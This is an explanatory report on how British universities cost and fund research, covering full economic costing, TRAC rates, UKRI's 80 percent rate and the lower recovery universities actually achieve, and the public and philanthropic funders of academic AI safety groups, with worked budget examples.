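# Full economic costing, university finances and AI safety grants in Britain

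## How British university research is paid for, and who funds AI safety work

British universities usually spend more on a research project than its funder gives them. A grant to study AI safety can cover salaries and computing time, but the researcher also needs a building, a library and a finance office to administer the grant, and the university has to pay for these whether or not the funder contributes. The whole cost of the project to the university, with a margin for future investment, is its full economic cost. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, normally pays 80 percent of the eligible costs, according to its *Research financial sustainability* (2025). At that rate, a project with a full economic cost of £500,000 would bring in £400,000 and leave the university to find £100,000. Grants from charities tend to leave the university with a larger share of the cost.

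The university covers the difference from its other income. Some of that is a flexible government grant for research, and much of the rest is surplus from teaching. *Understanding universities' costs* (Salter and Cohen, 2025) found that teaching without public funding, which mostly means teaching overseas students, was the only main activity on which English universities as a whole made a surplus. Using a surplus from one activity to cover a loss on another is called cross-subsidy. Since 2023, many universities have had less money to spare for it.

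AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by doing something their makers did not intend. A large part of it is alignment research, which the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) defines as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The work needs people's time and computing, but rarely a laboratory, so a project costs less than one in, say, experimental chemistry. There is still a gap between the grant and the full economic cost, because a mathematician at a desk uses part of a building and a share of the central services.

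### Dual support

Public money for university research comes by two routes, a system called dual support. UKRI's research councils give grants for particular projects. Research England, also part of UKRI, gives English universities a block grant that they can spend across their research as they see fit. According to UKRI's *Our organisation*, the system uses both because project grants can respond to new ideas and national priorities, while block grants give institutions stability and room for long-term investment.

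Independent experts assess proposals for project grants, in keeping with the Haldane principle, which is now in statute. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation providing support through grants* (2025) summarises the principle as saying that funders decide best about projects after an evaluation of the quality and likely impact of the research. The block grant requires no proposal. Research England calculates it by formula, and most of it is called quality-related research funding, or QR. For the academic year 2026–27, Research England (2026) set QR at £2,024 million, 1.88 percent more than the year before. QR has five elements, each calculated on its own basis.

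| Element of QR | 2026–27 budget (£ million) | What the allocation reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream QR | 1,327 | Quality and volume of research |
| Research degree supervision | 350 | Supervision of postgraduate research students |
| Charity support fund | 223 | Research that charities fund |
| Business research element | 116 | Research that businesses fund |
| National research libraries | 7 | Five libraries of national importance |

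The measure of quality and volume comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that the funding bodies run every three to seven years. Universities submit examples of their research and its effects outside academia, and describe the environment they provide for it. Panels of senior academics and research users grade the submissions. UKRI's *QR funding and the REF* (2024) notes that the mainstream allocations are fairly stable from year to year because the grades stand until the next exercise. The elements that depend on students, charities and businesses vary more. Research England covers only England, so an AI safety team in Edinburgh or Glasgow comes under Scotland's own funding body, which has equivalent grants, as do those of Wales and Northern Ireland.

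The two routes are roughly equal in size. On Salter and Cohen's figures, universities received about £2 billion from the research councils' competitive project funding in 2023–24, and about the same from QR. UKRI (2026) budgeted £815 million for applicant-led research, in which researchers choose their own subject, in the financial year 2026–27, against £2,258 million for QR. (This QR figure is for a financial year and is not directly comparable with Research England's.) UKRI budgeted a further £885 million for strategic programmes and targeted research, where it has a larger say in the subject. A proposal on AI safety might fit either category of project funding.

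QR is valuable to universities because they are free to choose how they spend it. According to Times Higher Education's *Does the UK really need a dual-support system for research?*, it allows them to make up the gap between the value of a project grant and the actual cost of the research. However, no rule requires them to use it that way. Salter and Cohen stress that a university may spend QR on any research or knowledge exchange, and need not distribute it on the same basis as it was awarded. For example, a group that wins a charity's grant may increase its university's share of the charity support fund, if the grant counts under the rules, but see none of the extra money because the university may decide that a different department needs it more.

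This also makes the effect of QR on any one group hard to trace. Research England publishes how much each university receives, but not how the money is divided within it. It has been piloting a programme to make the use of its institutional research funding more visible. Subject to the pilot's results, it plans to extend the programme alongside a review of that funding that will run until 2030 (Research England, 2026). For now, outsiders can tell that QR helps universities cover losses on grants in general, but not how much of it reaches an AI safety group. The money is also very concentrated. Salter and Cohen report that 21 institutions receive 66 percent of QR and its knowledge-exchange counterpart combined, so universities differ considerably in their ability to absorb a loss on a grant.

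### The funders

UKRI brings together seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, which supports business. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the most important council for AI, and its head also leads UKRI's AI programme. UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026 and listed "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" among six priority areas. Little of the resulting work is labelled as AI safety. In August 2026, for example, UKRI and EPSRC opened a call for research on explainable AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can account for. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) offered £12.05 million in total, with at most £602,500 for each award, and listed safety and reliability among the things that better explanations might improve. Estimates of public funding for AI safety will depend on whether they count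 grants like these.

EPSRC's largest recent investment in university AI is less closely related to safety. In June 2026 the government announced two laboratories for fundamental AI research, one of them led by David Barber at UCL with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Even for these laboratories, which the government chose as a national priority, the grant doesn't cover the full cost. EPSRC's call for proposals, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, allowed a full economic cost of up to £7.5 million for the first 18 months of research and offered to fund up to 80 percent of it. At the maximum cost, the universities would have to pay at least £1.5 million themselves.

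The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It does its own research on advanced AI and makes grants, most of all through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and some included computing credits as well. AISI had expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. AISI's earlier schemes were smaller. Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge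 Fund with awards of £50,000 to £200,000, and a set of 20 projects on the risks of AI to infrastructure and other systems society relies on.

The Alignment Project's £27 million cannot all be counted as public money for British groups, because the fund is international and only partly public. Of the three projects that AISI chose to illustrate it, one comes from Yale and MIT, one from Stanford, and one from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other funders include UKRI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic organisations. A university may therefore be spending a technology company's money even though it deals with a government department over the grant.

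The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public agency, separate from UKRI, that backs ambitious and uncertain research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to use AI agents to model critical systems and to verify mathematically that those systems behave safely. Some teams are designing a formal language in which people, and later AI systems, can describe a part of the world and state what would count as safe. A computer could then check a proof that a given controller meets those safety requirements. The work is mathematics and theoretical computer science, and its main expense is likely to be researchers' salaries.

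Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is the best-known philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes, and that it has funded AI safety since 2015, well before most governments took an interest. It now also directs money for other donors, which came to over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025. Other philanthropic organisations in the field include Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy, which both back the Alignment Project.

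### University groups

AI safety work in British universities often happens in a team led by one or two academics, with researchers on fixed-term contracts and some doctoral students, and less often in an institute with its own building and budget. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives a fair picture of the more mathematical work. As of September 2026, it listed active projects at Oxford under Alessandro Abate, on the formal certification of AI agents, and under Sam Staton, on the mathematics of probability. Radu Calinescu leads a team at York that is building a framework for modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, at Southampton and Heriot-Watt, works with Robert Atkey at Strathclyde on a logic for verifying machine learning. Alex Kavvos at Bristol and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham also lead active projects.

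ARIA lists other projects as closed, including Ohad Kammar's at Edinburgh and Fabio Zanasi's at UCL. "Closed" refers to the grant, so the academics may still be in their posts and working on the subject, although a team that relied on the grant to pay its junior researchers would have to find their salaries elsewhere. A list of ARIA's grant-holders includes only groups with public money, so it shows that such groups exist and are at work, but not how typical they are or what other income they have.

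### Two claims to test

These arrangements might suggest that academic AI safety groups in Britain depend on public money. If almost every grant leaves part of the cost uncovered, a group can survive only in a university that can cover the rest. Public funders supply both the block grant that helps universities do this and many of the project grants that contribute most towards overheads. The arrangements might also suggest that universities have become cautious about philanthropic money. Some philanthropic funders cap what they pay towards overheads, so their grants can leave a larger gap, and a university short of cash might prefer its researchers to apply elsewhere.

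Both are inferences from the funding rules, and confirming them would require evidence about actual groups. The rules show what a grant costs a university on paper, but not how the university responds. Salter and Cohen suggest one reason why universities carry on with research at a loss: it may improve their position in international league tables, which attracts overseas students and allows higher fees. A prominent AI safety group could be worth having for that reason, whoever pays for it. The full economic cost also includes some costs that the university would have had to meet anyway. Taking on one more researcher does not usually require a new building, for example, so a vice-chancellor may reasonably care more about the extra cash going out than about the full cost.

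Evidence for the first claim would be several years of income figures for particular groups, broken down by funder, and an account of what happened to those groups when a public grant ended. Evidence for the second would be cases in which a university refused or delayed a philanthropic grant, or asked the funder for more money, because of the overhead rate.

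## What a full economic cost contains and how it is calculated

A university calculates the full economic cost of a research project by adding what the project itself will spend to a share of what the university already spends on staff, buildings and central services. It budgets the project's spending in the ordinary way and estimates the share using a national method called the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC). In desk-based research such as AI safety, the estimated share can be larger than the project's own spending.

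### The components

Directly incurred costs arise only because the project exists. They include a newly hired researcher's salary, travel, and a cloud computing subscription. A university has to charge what it actually spends on them and keep records. UKRI's *Funding assurance programme* includes checks on samples of grants, and auditors have found several cases in which universities lacked evidence for their staff costs.

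Directly allocated costs are a project's estimated share of resources that the university already has. For an AI safety group, these are mainly the time of permanent academics and the use of buildings. Imperial College London's *Introduction to Costing and Pricing* bases researchers' time estimates on a standard year of 220 days, or 1,650 hours, whatever their contracts specify, so a tenth of a professor's time is 22 days. The estimates include time spent doing the research, managing the project and supervising its staff, but not teaching, committee work or writing grant proposals. Imperial then costs this time using an average for the professor's pay band instead of the individual's salary.

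The charge for buildings, usually called estates costs, covers maintenance, utilities, rent, insurance, cleaning, security and depreciation, which is the loss in value of buildings and equipment as they age.

Indirect costs are a project's share of central services such as finance, personnel, computing support and the library, along with some departmental services and general office supplies. Bournemouth University's *Estate costs* gives an older list that also includes the time academics spend on support work outside teaching, research and other main activities. A project's cost can therefore include both the days a professor spends on the project and a small part of the professor's administrative time, which is shared across all projects.

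Universities add the sustainability margin to their recorded spending before they work out their annual rates, as UKRI (2022) explains, so it reaches a project through the estates and indirect charges and not as a separate budget line. They add it because their accounts may not fully reflect what they need to invest in buildings and equipment. The University of Dundee's *Full Economic Costing (fEC)* describes the total as "the true cost without any surplus", which is correct only if the margin counts as a cost.

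The way a university accounts for computing can noticeably change the budget of a group that runs experiments on AI models. Cloud computing bought for a project is a directly incurred cost and appears in the budget. But Imperial College London includes most of the equipment it already owns in its estates rate, and charges separately only for facilities on an approved list. A group that uses an existing cluster may therefore have no computing line in its budget, even though it uses as much computing as a group that buys cloud services.

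### An example project

Suppose a university hires one full-time researcher for a year to work on AI safety, and a professor spends a tenth of their time leading the project. The university multiplies its estates and indirect rates by the project's 1.1 full-time-equivalent researchers. The table gives the cost in round figures, and then at the rates UKRI published for the sector in 2025–26. Half of universities have rates between the lower and upper quartiles.

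| Component | Round figures | Lower-quartile rates | Upper-quartile rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, with employer's costs | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Computing and travel | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| A tenth of a professor's time | £12,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Estates | £11,000 | £8,000 | £13,000 |
| Indirect costs | £55,000 | £63,000 | £76,000 |
| Full economic cost | £148,000 | £153,000 | £171,000 |

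The salaries are realistic for a university that pays well. According to the University of Oxford (2026), a postdoctoral researcher on the normal scale costs between £50,501 and £61,363 a year to employ. A researcher at the top of that scale earns £47,779, and the university's tax and pension contributions make up the rest of the £61,363. Oxford's most senior non-clinical research grade costs up to £109,311, so £120,000 for a professor is plausible.

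The estates rate in the example, £10,000 for each full-time researcher, is within UKRI's range of £7,328 to £11,707 for work outside laboratories. The indirect rate of £50,000 is too low for most universities today. It would have been normal in 2020–21, when UKRI's *TRAC Quartile Rates* (2021) put the quartiles at £45,662 and £55,650. By 2025–26 they had risen to £57,503 and £68,839, an increase of about a quarter. The £148,000 project is therefore on the cheap side, and £153,000 to £171,000 would be a better guide to what most universities would now calculate. (Even this is approximate, because a university with high indirect costs may have cheap buildings, or the reverse.)

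Individual universities' rates can be well outside the middle of the range. The University of Cambridge's *Briefing note* gave an indirect rate of £58,495 in June 2019, already above the upper quartile for 2020–21. In its example of a three-year project with the same staffing as the one above, the researcher cost £135,000 and the indirect costs came to £193,034.

The estates charge also depends on the department. Imperial College London applies its laboratory estates rate to every academic department except Mathematics and the Business School. An AI safety project in the computing department would be costed at the laboratory rate even if the researchers needed only desks, while a similar project in Mathematics would be costed at the lower rate. At UKRI's quartile rates, the difference for the example project would be between £8,000 and £12,000 a year. Departments on the laboratory rate must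 also add a charge for technicians.

Universities also differ over which staff attract overheads. Imperial counts only people who make a "significant intellectual contribution" to the research and leaves out support staff. The University of Bath's *Overheads in research applications to UKRI* also applies estates and indirect charges to specialists, most technicians and professional staff. If an AI safety group employs a full-time software engineer to build its experiments, counting that person as a researcher adds £60,000 a year in overheads at the rates in the example, as much as the engineer might cost to employ. Imperial treats each doctoral student as a fifth of a researcher for indirect costs and half of one for non-laboratory estates, so a student would add £15,000 in overheads at the same rates.

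### Where the rates come from

In the 1990s, British universities could say what they spent but not what their research cost, because universities tend not to record which activity their staff and buildings are serving at a given time. As Salter and Cohen recount, a joint steering group began work on better costing in 1997. The following year the government, which doubted how openly universities accounted for public money, started its own review. This work led to TRAC in 1999.

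The government also worried that universities were charging too little for research. According to the University of St Andrews, it was concerned that low prices were causing serious weaknesses in the buildings and equipment that research depended on. The early TRAC figures supported the case for more money, and in 2004 the government promised that the research councils would pay close to the full economic cost by the early 2010s. Universities began applying the method to individual projects in September 2005.

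That required more detailed information than the original exercise. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Full Economic Costing (fEC) Background*, universities had to estimate academics' time on each project, charge more costs directly and find better ways to share out the rest. A university that failed to meet the minimum requirements could not bid on the basis of full economic cost and had to use default overhead rates. A university without a robust TRAC process still faces penalties. Under UKRI's *Estates* guidance, it may not charge for estates unless it is small enough for an exemption. It must also use the lower of its own indirect rate and a fixed one, according to UKRI's *Indirect costs*.

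To calculate its rates, a university starts with the spending in its published accounts and adds the sustainability margin. It assigns each cost that belongs wholly to one activity, such as a particular research project, to that activity. It divides the remaining costs among teaching, research and other activities using a measure of how much each uses the resource. For instance, it might share out the cost of student services by the number of students in each department and the cost of cleaning by floor area. The university then divides research's share of the estates and indirect costs by the number of full-time-equivalent researchers, as the University of Strathclyde's *Estates & indirect rates* explains. If central services for research cost £60 million and the university has 1,000 full-time-equivalent researchers, its indirect rate is £60,000 per researcher.

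The division depends heavily on how academics spend their time, because their pay is one of the largest costs and most of them do several kinds of work. Some universities have workload plans detailed enough to show the split between teaching, research and administration. Others survey their academics. Salter and Cohen report that some universities ask all the relevant staff about a whole academic year, once every three years, while others ask a representative sample every year. To divide building costs, universities need to know which activities use which rooms and to allow for the type of space, since a laboratory costs more to run than an office.

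The rates are updated every year, but from older data. UKRI based its quartiles for 2025–26 on universities' figures for 2023–24, adjusted for two years of inflation. If energy prices or wages rise faster than that adjustment allows, the rate will be too low for the year the research takes place. The University of Cambridge (2025) attributed a rise in the cost of its laboratory space partly to large increases in utilities and maintenance.

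Universities that receive less than £3 million a year in public research funding, averaged over five years, can avoid much of this work. They may rely on heads of department to say how academics divide their time, and do not need to survey all their space. In return, they must use the sector's lower-quartile rates for projects funded by research councils and government departments, unless their own rates are lower.

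### Cost, price and extra cash

A project's price is what the funder pays for it, which depends on the funder's rules and on what the university will accept. The University of Bath's *Full Economic Costing Policy* (2024) requires staff to cost every project in full even if the funder will pay only part of it. Imperial College London has the same policy, and forbids researchers from leaving out costs they expect the funder to reject. The £148,000 project costs the same whether a research council pays 80 percent of it or a foundation pays only the salary.

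The example also shows that a project's full cost can far exceed the extra cash it requires. The university would spend an extra £70,000 on the new researcher, computing and travel. Most of the other £78,000 covers things the university already pays for, though recruiting the researcher and administering the grant may add a little to its spending. If a foundation offered £80,000, the grant would be £68,000 short of the full economic cost, yet the university might end the year with up to £10,000 more in the bank than it would have had without the project.

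This makes a grant that pays little towards overheads look better than the full costing suggests, but the reasoning weakens as the number of projects grows. Salter and Cohen describe the same problem in teaching. Universities took on more British students at a loss because filling empty seats in a lecture theatre cost little, and some then had to hire staff and rent space. Twenty projects like the example would use £1.56 million a year in academics' time, buildings and services beyond their direct spending. A university could not absorb all of that without hiring people or taking resources from something else. Costs that look fixed this year can also change over several years, as the university decides whether to replace a retiring professor or give up a building. The extra cash is often the better guide for a decision about one small grant, while the full economic cost is more useful for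 deciding how much research to do.

The professor's time is the hardest cost to assess, because the university will pay the salary whether or not the project goes ahead. Whether the £12,000 is a cost of the project depends on what the professor would otherwise do with the 22 days. If the university has to hire a temporary lecturer to take over a course, it spends extra money, though perhaps less than £12,000. If the professor gives up work that another funder would have paid for, the university loses that income. But if the professor would have done much the same research without a grant, the project adds nothing to the university's spending on salaries, and any payment towards the professor's time is a gain.

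A TRAC costing includes the same £12,000 in all of these cases. This makes sense as a record of where the university's resources go, because the professor works on the project for 22 days, and if the grant does not pay for those days, teaching income or some other source must. But a head of department cannot tell from the costing whether the university would save £12,000 by turning the grant down.

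The professor's time also adds to the overheads. At the rates in the example, a tenth of a full-time post adds £6,000 in estates and indirect charges. This applies even if the professor is retired and unpaid, because Imperial College London counts the time of emeritus and visiting academics in the same way. There is some logic to this, since an unpaid professor still uses an office and the library. To avoid charging for the same time twice, Imperial does not allow a researcher's time, or the related overheads, in a project's costing if a research council, government department or charity is funding a fellowship whose costing already includes all of that researcher's time.

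### How reliable the figures are

Many complaints about TRAC concern the data on academics' time. Guidance on the Lancaster University website, from the period when project costing began, called time allocation "the most contentious issue" but defended it, arguing that universities could not plan how to fund their academics' work without knowing what the work was. Two decades later, Salter and Cohen still found academics who doubted that the reported figures were accurate.

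Some universities do not meet the minimum standards. According to *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, ten UK institutions filed action plans to correct failures to comply with the requirements for their 2024–25 returns, down from seventeen a year earlier. Six of the ten had problems with their time surveys or workload plans, most often low response rates or plans that covered too few staff. Five had not held oversight meetings often enough, and three had not properly reviewed their data on space or the measures they used to share out costs. The number with problems is probably higher than ten, because some institutions admitted in their returns that they had not complied but did not file a plan. Still, about 150 institutions submit usable returns, so most apparently met the requirements.

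Mistakes in the time data affect the cost of a single project less than the total cost of a university's research. If academics overstate how much research they do, the university assigns too much of its central spending to research, but it also counts too many full-time-equivalent researchers. The indirect rate is that spending divided by the number of researchers, so the errors partly cancel out. They do not cancel out in the total, which makes figures for the deficit on research more vulnerable to them.

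Universities also have considerable discretion in how they calculate costs, which makes comparisons between them difficult. At a meeting of the University of Bath's academic staff, someone complained that an hour of microscopy there cost ten times what other universities charged, and that some universities did not cost their facilities at all (University of Bath's *Academic Assembly meeting minutes 10 December 2025* (2025)). Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in costs, but two universities could follow the rules and still report different costs for the same experiment.

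The national figures do not isolate AI safety because they divide research by type of funder, not by subject or research council. The Office for Students also counts overseas charities as "industry", together with British and foreign companies. A grant from an American philanthropic funder such as Coefficient Giving would therefore normally count as industry funding, and the published figure for UK charities could be a poor guide to how much of the cost such grants cover.

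The sustainability margin has a different weakness. It depends partly on predictions, because a university calculates it from its average earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation over three past years and three forecast ones. Across England and Northern Ireland, the margin came to 7.3 percent of full economic costs in 2024–25. At that rate, about £11,000 of the example project's £148,000 would be margin. The margin is large enough to turn a surplus in the accounts into a deficit under TRAC. Institutions in England and Northern Ireland had a combined operating surplus of £1,370 million that year, but a shortfall of £2,146 million against their full economic costs.

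The margin is meant to represent the surplus that a university needs, but the formula is based on what the university has earned and expects to earn. A university with low earnings and buildings in disrepair may need to invest more than others, yet the formula produces a smaller margin and so a lower full economic cost. In 2024–25, five institutions had negative average earnings, and their margin was set at zero. Optimistic forecasts raise the margin and make research look more expensive. The method for sharing out the margin also changed that year, to deal separately with student residences. This reduced the reported cost of research by an estimated 0.9 percent, so part of any apparent improvement since the previous year comes from the new method.

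The best argument for TRAC is that it starts from audited accounts. Apart from the margin, a university can only divide up money it has spent, so if it assigns too much to research, it must assign too little to teaching or something else. TRAC also covers nearly all the large universities, which no other source on their costs does. Salter and Cohen cite a 2021 review by the accountancy firm KPMG, which found that most institutions saw a benefit in the national data and that many used their own figures for more than the compulsory return.

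More detailed costing would help with some of the weaknesses, but it would require more surveys and administration, and the results might not justify the work. Regulators dropped the requirement for a separate TRAC return on teaching in 2023, largely because the data weren't useful enough for the effort involved. Moderate errors may be tolerable for a single grant. If both overhead rates in the example were wrong by 20 percent, the full economic cost would be between £135,000 and £161,000, still around twice the £70,000 that the project spends directly.

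## The 80 percent rate and why universities recover about 70

On its usual terms, a research council would pay 80 percent of the £148,000 cost of the example project, or £118,400, and the university would have to find the other £29,600. But universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered, on average, only 69.8 percent of the full economic cost of their research-council work in 2024–25, according to the Office for Students. At that rate, the university would receive about £103,000 for the project and have to find £45,000, about 50 percent more than at the 80 percent rate.

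### The rule and its exceptions

Applicants must show UKRI the whole cost of a project, and the university must agree to use "other resources" to cover the part that UKRI does not pay (EPSRC, *Costs you can apply for*).

UKRI pays some costs, which it calls exceptions, in full. Applicants can claim them only where the call for proposals says so, according to UKRI's *How to include costs in your application*. UKRI will not pay some other costs at all, including basic computing equipment, contingency funds and journal publication. An AI safety group may be able to ask for specialist computing, depending on the call, but not for ordinary laptops.

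The ban on contingency funds has the widest effect, because it makes 80 percent a ceiling. If a project costs more than expected, UKRI's payment normally stays the same and the recovery rate falls. If salaries or travel cost less than expected, the university may charge only what it actually spends on them, so it can't use the savings to offset overruns.

UKRI does not ask applicants to justify their estates and indirect costs, which come to £66,000 in the example project. An applicant can lower the budget by putting down less of the professor's time, but cannot change the overhead rates. Putting down less time saves part of the £12,000 for the professor and the overheads charged on that time.

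### Where the rate came from

According to the University of Reading's *Introduction to full economic costing*, the government broadly accepted the evidence of under-funding in the early TRAC figures and provided extra money in its 2002 spending review. It then consulted on changes to dual support and, at the universities' request, gave them another year to prepare for costing individual projects. In July 2004 ministers announced that the research councils would pay a single percentage, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament.

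A single percentage would give a mathematician and a chemist the same share of their costs, however different their budgets. The councils began at 80 percent when universities started submitting fully costed bids. The block grant is a reason to pay less than 100 percent, but it doesn't determine the figure, and it is unclear why the councils chose 80.

Salter and Cohen quote a 2004 government promise to pay close to the full economic cost by the early 2010s, which suggests that the government expected the rate to rise above 80 percent. Although 80 percent could be called close, the government would hardly have allowed so long to reach a rate that the councils were paying from the start. The standard rate is still 80 percent two decades later.

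### What the 70 percent measures

In 2024–25, universities in England and Northern Ireland received £2,544 million for research-council work that cost them £3,644 million, a shortfall of £1,100 million. The 20 percent of the cost that universities agree to pay accounts for £729 million of this. The other £371 million is because they recovered 69.8 percent of the cost instead of 80 percent. Across the UK, the recovery rate was 70.1 percent.

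The rate had been 68.0 percent the year before. The new method for sharing out the sustainability margin raised the recovery rate for research as a whole by about 0.6 percentage points, so it may explain a third of the increase. Universities also counted £55 million of new capital grants as income for research-council work, and accounting rules often require them to record such grants in full in the year they arrive. Without that money, the rate would have been about 68.3 percent. In 2025, UKRI said the rate had ranged from 69 to 74 percent over the previous five years, with a downward trend.

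UKRI could pay exactly 80 percent of every budget it approved and universities might still report a recovery rate of 70 percent. The 80 percent applies to the university's estimate of a project's cost before it starts. The 70 percent comes from annual returns, in which universities divide their actual spending among all their activities. UKRI warns that the difference in method makes the results difficult to compare.

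If the £2,544 million was 80 percent of the costs in the original bids, those costs came to about £3,180 million. In their annual returns, universities later reported that the work cost £3,644 million, about 15 percent more. Some of the difference is real extra cost, and some may come from the way universities measure their academics' time.

The "research councils" category in the annual returns also includes grants from the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Society of Edinburgh, which have their own funding rules. It excludes doctoral training, which has its own category and a much lower recovery rate. An AI safety group with several UKRI-funded students could therefore lose more on its council funding than the 70 percent recovery rate implies.

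### Why projects cost more than their budgets

UKRI commissioned a study of the shortfall from the Innovation and Research Caucus, a group of academics that it also funds. In October and November 2024, the researchers interviewed senior staff at 31 universities and research institutes, including heads of research offices, finance chiefs and pro-vice-chancellors. Vorley, Roper and Nelles report in *Understanding low levels of FEC cost recovery on UKRI grants* that almost all of them blamed equipment and facilities, under-costed staff time, and inflation. About half also raised administration, matched funding and delays. These counts don't measure how much money each problem costs.

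Universities find it hard to divide the cost of equipment that several projects share, or that serves both research and teaching. Academics also resist charging the full cost of a facility because it makes their bids look expensive. One research-intensive university said its bids included the full cost of very few facilities. Energy prices then rose sharply, which existing projects had not budgeted for. These problems affect AI safety groups less than laboratory scientists, unless the groups use a university computing cluster whose charges are below full cost.

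Universities can also recover less than 80 percent of the full cost of software engineers, whom AI safety groups often need. One university had several working at a national facility, and the research councils paid all of their direct costs but none of their indirect costs. If an engineer costs £60,000 to employ and attracts another £60,000 in overheads, as in the earlier example, the university would receive £60,000 under this arrangement, compared with £96,000 at 80 percent of the full economic cost.

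Managers told Vorley and colleagues that academics put too little of their own time into bids because they think a cheaper bid is more likely to win. One manager was "slightly horrified" to find grants on which academics had put down about 2 percent of their time, which is 33 hours in Imperial College London's standard year. The researchers didn't interview academics as applicants, so this account of their motives is second-hand. It is plausible, though, because academics can change their own time more easily than any other part of the budget.

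If a professor puts down 2 percent of their time in the bid and later reports 10 percent in the university's time survey, the annual return will include the full 10 percent and the recovery rate will fall. But the survey could also be wrong. Some surveys let academics enter all the hours they work, including those beyond their contracts, and the university then converts these into percentages. Workload plans can be misleading too, because they show how the university expects academics to divide their time rather than how they actually do. Different teams usually prepare the bids and the annual returns, so a university may never compare the two figures for the same professor.

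**Inflation.** A university has to fix its costs when it applies, and the project may not start for another year or more. UKRI then adds an allowance for inflation, called indexation, based on the GDP deflator, which measures prices across the whole economy. Interviewees complained that the rate had been below 1 percent for years. The costs of university pay, promotions and energy can rise faster than that.

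The effect builds up over time. The typical indirect rate rose by about a quarter between 2020–21 and 2025–26, or roughly 4.5 percent a year. Suppose all of a project's costs rise at that rate, while the grant rises by 0.81 percent a year, UKRI's previous indexation rate. Three years after the university costed the project, UKRI would be paying 72 percent of the cost. At the current indexation rate of 2.48 percent, it would be paying 75 percent. Inflation could therefore explain much of the gap on a long project even if the original budget was accurate, although costs may rise more slowly in future.

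Universities sometimes offer matched funding, which is extra money or staff time, to make a bid more attractive or because the call requires it. If the university added £15,000 of a second academic's time to the example project, the cost would rise to £163,000. UKRI would still pay £118,400, so the recovery rate would drop to 73 percent. Interviewees disagreed about whether such offers helped. One said universities produced "works of fiction" to justify them.

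Universities often spend money on recruitment and contracts before a grant formally starts, and they generally can't claim it back. Exchange rates can also move while an application is pending. One university had to find £27,000 because it had costed equipment in a foreign currency, apparently yen, and the application took 18 months to succeed. Universities can also lose income when researchers leave. According to UKRI, if a researcher leaves more than six months before the funded post ends and the university doesn't find a suitable replacement, it must claim proportionately less for overheads. At the rates in the example, if a researcher left seven months early and wasn't replaced, the university would lose £28,000 in income, but its buildings and library would cost much the same.

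Administration was a greater concern for smaller universities than for members of the Russell Group, which represents large research universities. A university with only a few grants has to spread the cost of its research office over fewer projects. Audits add to the work, and one team said it had stopped everything else for three months to deal with a UKRI audit.

### The hidden costs of applying

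In September 2026 the same researchers published a second report, *Invisible Obligations*, on costs that do not appear in a project's budget (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2026). From interviews with leaders of research support, they found that the cost of supporting applications was beginning to strain universities. Some universities had limited the research time they fund themselves, while others had scaled back support for applicants and grant-holders. *Universities grasp the nettle of research cost recovery* (Salmon, 2026) gives examples of costs that are hard to price or recover, including data storage, negotiating contracts and security checks on research.

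Research managers describe similar cuts. The Association of Research Managers and Administrators (ARMA) held workshops with more than 60 of them in Leeds and London. ARMA's *Research cannot be treated as a cost to manage* reports that universities were reviewing which funding opportunities they could afford to pursue and reducing their professional staff. Mentoring and small grants to start new projects were especially vulnerable because their benefits take years to appear.

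Failed applications account for some of the hidden cost, since no grant pays for them. In the Alignment Project, for example, which is not a UKRI scheme, more than nine in ten applications failed. Some UKRI schemes limit how many applications each university may submit, which reduces failures but requires universities to hold their own contests first. UKRI argues that this still saves work overall because fewer people write and review full proposals.

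These costs probably do more to explain why research is expensive than why recovery falls below 80 percent. A university's indirect rate already includes the cost of its research office, so if the office grows, the rate will eventually rise and UKRI will pay 80 percent of the increase on new grants. Hidden costs widen the gap only when they grow faster than the rate or when the rules exclude them. If a university cuts its research office, it might report a better recovery rate while giving its AI safety researchers less help.

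### Trimming a capped AI safety bid

Many calls limit the size of a bid. Suppose one allows a full economic cost of up to £136,000, and the AI safety group wants to submit its £148,000 project. The table shows three ways to fit within the limit.

| Response to the limit | Cost in the bid | UKRI pays | Actual cost | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the project from 12 months to 11 | £135,700 | £108,500 | £135,700 | 80% |
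| Cut the professor's time to 2 percent, on paper only | £133,600 | £106,900 | £148,000 | 72% |
| Bid for £136,000 and absorb the rest | £136,000 | £108,800 | £148,000 | 74% |

Cutting the professor's time from 10 percent to 2 percent removes £9,600 of salary and £4,800 of overheads from the bid. If the professor still spends a tenth of the year on the project, the university pays for the missing time. The financial result is almost the same as if the university had openly agreed to absorb the excess, but nobody has had to approve it. On a longer project with the same trimmed staffing, inflation at the rate assumed earlier would reduce recovery to about 68 percent by the third year after costing, even with the higher indexation.

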